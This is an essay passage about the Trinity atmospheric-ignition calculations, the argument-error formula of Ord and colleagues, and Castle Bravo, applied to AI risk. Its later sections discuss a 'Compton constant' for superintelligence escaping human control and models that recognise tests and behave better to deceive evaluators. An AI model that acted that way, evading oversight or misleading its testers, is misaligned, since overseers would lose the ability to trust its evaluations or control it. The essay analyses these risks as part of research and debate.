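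The preparations for Trinity give a better idea of what worried people from day to day. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes how the laboratory ordered a 214-ton steel vessel to save the plutonium if the bomb failed. The army also kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate people from the fallout. No precaution was possible against ignition, so the lack of one doesn't prove that everyone had dismissed the risk.

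The strongest evidence of remaining doubt is a letter that Teller wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the test. Teller argued that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists' conclusions depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make Trinity look riskier by comparison. But Fermi knew the wartime work and could have recognized an invented doubt. The letter suggests that Teller still saw a very small uncertainty in July 1945, while Bethe saw none.

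### What Hamming's check shows

Hamming's visitor came about three years after Bethe's first rebuttal. Somebody may still have had doubts, but people also check results they already believe. Bethe called a detailed study "absolutely essential" before testing any improved bomb, although he expected every conceivable bomb to be safe. By the summer of 1945 the laboratory had a final design, so it would have made sense to repeat an old calculation with current numbers. Or the question may have come from Washington again, as Serber said it often did.

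In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe that he feared the Navy's planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He also worried that the public would turn against science if scientists seemed careless. His letter reached Groves and may have prompted the 1946 report, though the report was finished only after the Navy had exploded two bombs in the Pacific. If so, the report was written to answer an outsider's worry, and Hamming's visitor may also have needed an answer for a worried outsider.

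The visitor's brusque answer about the cross sections also suggests that he regarded the physics as settled. If he had doubted it, he could have asked Bethe or Konopinski, who were at the same laboratory. Hamming had arrived only about three months earlier and may not have known about their work.

The word "probability" in Hamming's story is harder to explain. Buck's article, published 38 years before Hamming's talk, also described a calculated probability, so he may have picked up the idea from it or from a retelling. If someone at Los Alamos did calculate a probability, Buck's account of Compton becomes more believable. On the present evidence, though, Hamming was more likely checking a result that the theorists already accepted.

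The missing 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller would help because it would show which cross sections they used and how much confidence they expressed. Progress reports from Bethe's division and the computing group's job records from June and July 1945, if they survive, might show who asked for the check. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* draws on Oppenheimer's memorandum of 20 August 1942 on the Berkeley meeting and a taped 1986 interview with Konopinski, but uses them for the history of tritium. The sheet that Hamming checked would be the best evidence. If it reused the 1943 formulas, the check was probably routine, whereas new cross sections would mean somebody was still working on the physics just before the test.

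## What writers on AI risk take from the episode

Hamming seldom appears in writing on AI risk. Most authors who bring up Trinity mention only the ignition question or the 1946 report.

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström is typical. His *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) calls Trinity the "one striking predecessor" to what AI companies are now doing. He compares the 1946 report's closing call for more work with OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds the resemblance eerie. However, he writes as though Trinity went ahead despite the 1946 report, although the report came a year after the test. Many scientific papers also end by calling for more research.

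Critics of AI alarm also use the story. (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023) reproduces the start of a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, an AI risk sceptic. He calls ignition "a legitimate concern" and writes out the reaction the physicists feared.

The paper closest to Hamming's own worry is *Probing the Improbable* (2008), in which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how far to trust the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that this particle accelerator near Geneva might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Toby Ord later told the story of Compton's alarm in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival.

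### A calculation is no safer than its argument

Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors point out that this is the chance only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the expert's figure, slightly reduced. The second is the contribution of argument error: the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is.

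They illustrate this with invented numbers. The argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the expert refined the calculation and got one in a trillion instead, the total would hardly move.

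A very small probability should reassure people less than it seems to. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake. Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible is the limiting case. It makes P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, zero. All the remaining risk is in the second term, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs.

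Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. If the calculations are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations)

Hamming could improve only the last factor, the arithmetic. Suppose, again for illustration, that the theory of nuclear reactions had a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model of burning air 99%, and the arithmetic 98% before he checked it. The chance of a flaw somewhere was then about 3.1%, and would fall to about 1.1% if his check raised the arithmetic to 99.99%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about the model, which includes the cross sections, and checking the arithmetic could not reduce it.

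It is hard to say how often serious arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. These rates are poor guides to a question that several of the best physicists of the time had gone over repeatedly for three years. Many errors also don't affect an argument's conclusion.

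A better comparison is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Physicists had estimated that the risk of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was less than two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the accelerator was safe despite the flaw.

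### The objection that the formula proves too much

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Anyone who wants an alarming answer can choose a large value for it. The table, whose numbers are all illustrative, holds the stated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Overall risk |
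|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. They therefore work backwards from a tolerable harm. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the overall risk must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. This is a fair reply if one accepts that the experimenters must prove safety, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

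Another version of the objection is that nobody can completely rule out a disaster from dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A reader made a similar point about Trinity in the comments on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, which had a section on lessons from Oppenheimer. The reader wrote that the atmosphere might also have ignited because nobody set off the bomb, so the newsletter's readers needed "a model-agnostic reason" to think one outcome more likely than the other.

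There was such a reason for Trinity, since a bomb heats air and hot nuclei react faster. But anyone who still accepts that physics after the argument fails should also accept the rest of it. Neither Bethe's comparison with the slow burning of stars nor the bomb's limited energy depended on the details of any ignition calculation. Because both would hold even if the calculation were wrong, P(X | not A) was very small for Trinity, probably far below the one in a thousand of the worked example.

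Independent arguments also reduce the risk of error. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's 2008 safety analysis used three. First, any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, yet it has survived. Third, if both those arguments were wrong, black holes should already have destroyed dense stars, which still exist. The two Los Alamos arguments, about energy losses and the weakness of the bomb, were less independent because the same people made both using much of the same physics.

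Very small probabilities can be trustworthy. Ord and colleagues cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that running a lottery requires predicting probabilities below one in a million. Lottery operators, though, know exactly how the draw works and can repeat it. Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

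In a Pascal's mugging, someone describes a disaster so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price answers the objection that worrying about AI is a case of this by noting that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a good answer, but it also means that the argument-error formula adds little to the case for worrying about AI, because a small chance of a flaw barely changes a stated risk of, say, 10%.

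The formula lowers high estimates of risk. Suppose an argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, but there is a one in five chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. So the formula gives a reason to be less confident both to a developer who calls the risk of a new model negligible and to a pessimist who is nearly certain of doom.

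### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues take an example of a bad mistake by excellent physicists from Los Alamos itself. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died from the radiation.

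The bomb contained two forms of lithium. The designers were counting on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium that then fuses with deuterium. They expected lithium-7 to do nothing, but a fast neutron can break it into a helium nucleus, a tritium nucleus and another neutron. This made far more tritium than they had planned for. Their model had left out this reaction, although the theory was adequate and the arithmetic may have been perfect.

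In *Which Future?*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) says he is glad that the mistake was over the lithium at Castle Bravo and that it was "the nitrogen calculation they got right". His main fear is of destructive technologies that nobody has yet imagined, which a superintelligence might find much faster than people would. Castle Bravo is a better precedent for that than ignition, which Teller had thought of three years before the Trinity test.

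The Castle Bravo test is strong evidence that talented physicists can miss an important reaction even when the stakes are high. It is much weaker evidence about atmospheric ignition. Bravo's yield was two to four times the prediction, but Trinity fell short of what ignition needed by a factor of more than a hundred million. The comparison would be more worrying for a bomb large enough to heat the air to 10 MeV, because doubling the energy supply would more than cancel the safety factor of 1.6.

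The two calculations also had different purposes. Castle Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so their estimate could be too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit on the danger and deliberately overestimated it. One failure and one success also don't mean that Los Alamos got half its calculations wrong. People remember Castle Bravo because it went wrong and have less reason to remember the tests that went as predicted.

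### The Compton constant

Tegmark returned to the subject with three colleagues from MIT in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They define the Compton constant as the probability that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will escape human control. They name it after Arthur Compton's supposed estimate of the ignition risk and hope that better estimates for AI would influence policy in the same way.

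They call the story "apocryphal" and change it in two ways. They print the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Pearl Buck's three in a million, and they treat Compton's limit as an estimate that persuaded him to support Trinity. The constant named after Compton therefore measures how large the risk is, not how much risk is too much, as his number did.

Häggström describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept before giving up on advanced AI. Aaronson set his own at 2%, more than 6,000 times Compton's limit, on the grounds that AI might save humanity from other dangers. A decision requires both this threshold and an estimate of the Compton constant, so a developer could publish an excellent estimate and people could still disagree about what to do.

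Repeating the risk makes it worse. If an attempt to control a superintelligence has a probability *p* of failing permanently, and people make such attempts at intervals of length τ, the chance of still being in control after a time *t* is

P(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

Engels and colleagues call the time at which this falls to one half the control half-life. It is between six and seven attempts when *p* is 10%, about 34 at Aaronson's 2%, and about 231,000 at three in a million. Häggström makes the same point about accepting a 2% risk separately for every new model. The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but a run of safe systems would be some evidence that the next is safe too, unless it is much more capable than they were. Bethe faced the same difficulty with bombs, so he wanted a new study for each improved design.

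By December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published a calculated Compton constant. There are only personal opinions. Engels and colleagues cite 10–20% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at a Fortune event in 2023, and a negligible figure from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, reports that several Anthropic employees wrote online in September 2026 that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. These statements show how worried some insiders are, but none is a calculation that an outsider could check as Hamming checked his.

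Engels and colleagues suggest estimating the number from realistic tests in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Hamming's neighbour at the Pasadena dinner made a similar estimate for space flights, but it turned out to measure the reliability of the simulation rather than of the flights. A capable AI model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would otherwise, whereas nitrogen nuclei react the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them. Häggström therefore considers developers' safety tests largely circular, because the results can be trusted only if the model is not deceiving its testers.

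### Objections to the analogy

Some writers draw a more favourable lesson about the physicists. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* rejects the word "irresponsible" because they did the calculations and reviewed them together before the test. Matheny, in the passage CSET reproduces, concludes that "We should do better" and wants careful risk assessments before anyone uses AI in missile warning systems. Los Alamos did roughly what he asks for, since the ignition calculations came before Trinity. It is less clear that the project would have stopped if the calculations had shown an unacceptable risk. Compton reportedly said it should, but that situation never arose.

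AI developers would find this example hard to follow even if they wanted to. The physicists knew what a fire in the air would need in order to spread, and they could use known laws to calculate how fast it would lose energy. AI has no comparable law, so nobody can calculate a ratio like the physicists' 1.6 between the forces that keep a superintelligence under control and the forces that work against them. Optimists have the same problem. Newport, a computer scientist, argues that superintelligence is many technical innovations away and that AI companies have no idea how to build it, but this is a forecast about research, and no known law sets a minimum number of innovations. Since neither side can calculate a bound, much depends on who bears the burden of proof, which Häggström places on the developers.

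The question of consent doesn't depend on the physics. In 1945 a handful of people decided that the risk was acceptable, and because the project was secret, nobody else could object. Compton's limit of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths in the world's population at the time, fewer than the war killed on an average day. The limit was not excessive by this measure, but the measure leaves out the later generations that extinction would have prevented, and the people who bore the risk included billions who had no say in the war.

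Häggström accepts that requiring each individual's consent cannot work, since giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent from an informed public. The investment firm a16z tells a related parable about McBombalds, a private company that builds the atomic bomb. The company writes its own memo on igniting the atmosphere, decides that the risk is too low to justify shutting the project down, and keeps its own arsenal. Even a correct memo would not settle whether a company should make that decision.

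The simplest objection is that the fear was wrong. Bethe told Horgan that the whole idea was "such absolute nonsense", and it would be odd to treat a false alarm as a reason for alarm about something else. The episode gives no evidence that AI is dangerous. But a list of past fears about the end of the world can't show that such fears are always mistaken, because nobody would be left to add one that came true. Tegmark and Bostrom make the same point about the accelerator. Later measurements and theory are better evidence than survival that ignition was a false alarm, because they explain why the air could not have burned.
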